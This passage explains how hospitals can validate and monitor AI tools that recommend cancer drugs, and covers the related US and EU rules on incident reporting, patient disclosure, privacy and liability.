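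A published accuracy figure may not apply at another hospital, where the patients, sequencing panel and records differ. Testing the software on local cases first would show this. The number of cases needed depends on the error rate the hospital is willing to accept:

cases needed without a single error = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − highest acceptable error rate)

To be 95% confident that an AI tool's error rate is below 5%, a hospital needs to test it on 59 cases without finding an error. For a limit of 1%, it needs 299. Few tumour boards have 299 past cases with undisputed answers, so they can usually rule out only quite high error rates. A small test is more useful if it includes cases where a mistake would do the most harm, such as recommending imatinib for a T315I mutation or panitumumab without a RAS result.

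The hospital can then run the same cases again after every update to the model, the prompt or the database. It needs to know when an update happens, and a contract can require the company to announce changes and keep the old version available for comparison. If the software is regulated as a medical device in the United States, the company can agree with the FDA on a plan that lists the changes it may make and how it will test them, and then make those changes without a new application.

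In the EU, the AI Act will require providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale. The Commission must publish guidance on the monitoring plan, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. The Digital Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a single binding template. This gives companies more flexibility but may make it harder for researchers to compare monitoring data across products.

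### Reporting incidents

US manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, normally within 30 days. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and serious injuries to the manufacturer within ten working days. In the EU, manufacturers have 15 days to report most serious incidents and ten to report a death.

These reporting duties apply only to devices. A program that meets the FDA's four criteria is not a device, so if it recommends panitumumab for a patient with a RAS mutation, nobody has to report the error. The doctor can file a voluntary report or tell the company. Regulators will therefore learn the least about how well the doctor's review works with these programs, even though they rely on it most.

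Even for devices, the doctor has to suspect a software error before anyone can report it. A tumour that keeps growing is weak evidence of a wrong recommendation, as the vemurafenib example showed. Near misses, in which a doctor or pharmacist rejected a dangerous suggestion, are much easier to recognise, and hospitals could report those too.

### Consent and privacy

Patients consent to a treatment and its risks, but doctors do not usually ask for separate consent to the software that helped choose it, just as they do not for a laboratory's variant caller. Some places now require disclosure. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis, including for treatment recommendations, to tell their patients. The EU AI Act requires that people be told when a high-risk system helped make a decision about them, but not when the system is high-risk only because it is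 a medical device.

Disclosure matters most when the software is the main reason for the choice. A patient offered a drug for an unapproved use because a model linked it to a rare variant would want to know that, and whether a tumour board agreed. Disclosure matters less when the software only supports a standard treatment, such as osimertinib for L858R.

Pasting a report into a public chatbot also raises a privacy problem. A list of inherited variants can identify a patient even without a name, and it reveals something about the patient's relatives. Under US health privacy law, a hospital needs a contract with any company that handles identifiable patient data on its behalf. An oncologist with a personal chatbot account usually has no such contract. The EU's data protection law gives genetic data special protection.

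### Who pays for a mistake

In the United States, a doctor who prescribes the wrong drug can face a malpractice claim whether or not software suggested it. The fourth criterion may strengthen the developer's position. The developer's software is exempt from the device rules because the doctor is supposed to judge independently, so the developer can argue that the doctor should have caught the error. No court seems to have ruled on this argument in a case about an AI system's choice of cancer drug.

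Patients would also have trouble proving that the mistake harmed them. Courts generally ask whether it was more likely than not the cause. The 25% higher death rate in PRIME means that panitumumab caused roughly 0.25 / 1.25, or 20%, of the deaths at any given time among the patients with a RAS mutation who took it. That is well short of the 50% that the standard implies. Harm from a missed drug can be easier to prove. In the melanoma trial, 36% of patients on dacarbazine had died after six months, compared with 16% of those on vemurafenib, so about 56% of the deaths on dacarbazine would not have happened by then on vemurafenib. These are averages, and courts look at the individual patient. Some US states also compensate patients for a lost chance of survival.

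A new EU Product Liability Directive will make claims against developers easier. It expressly counts software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. When technical complexity makes a defect or its effect too hard to prove, a court can presume it if the patient shows that it is likely. The directive excludes free open-source software developed outside a business. The Commission also proposed a separate directive on liability for AI but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Claims against the doctor or hospital still depend on each country's own law.
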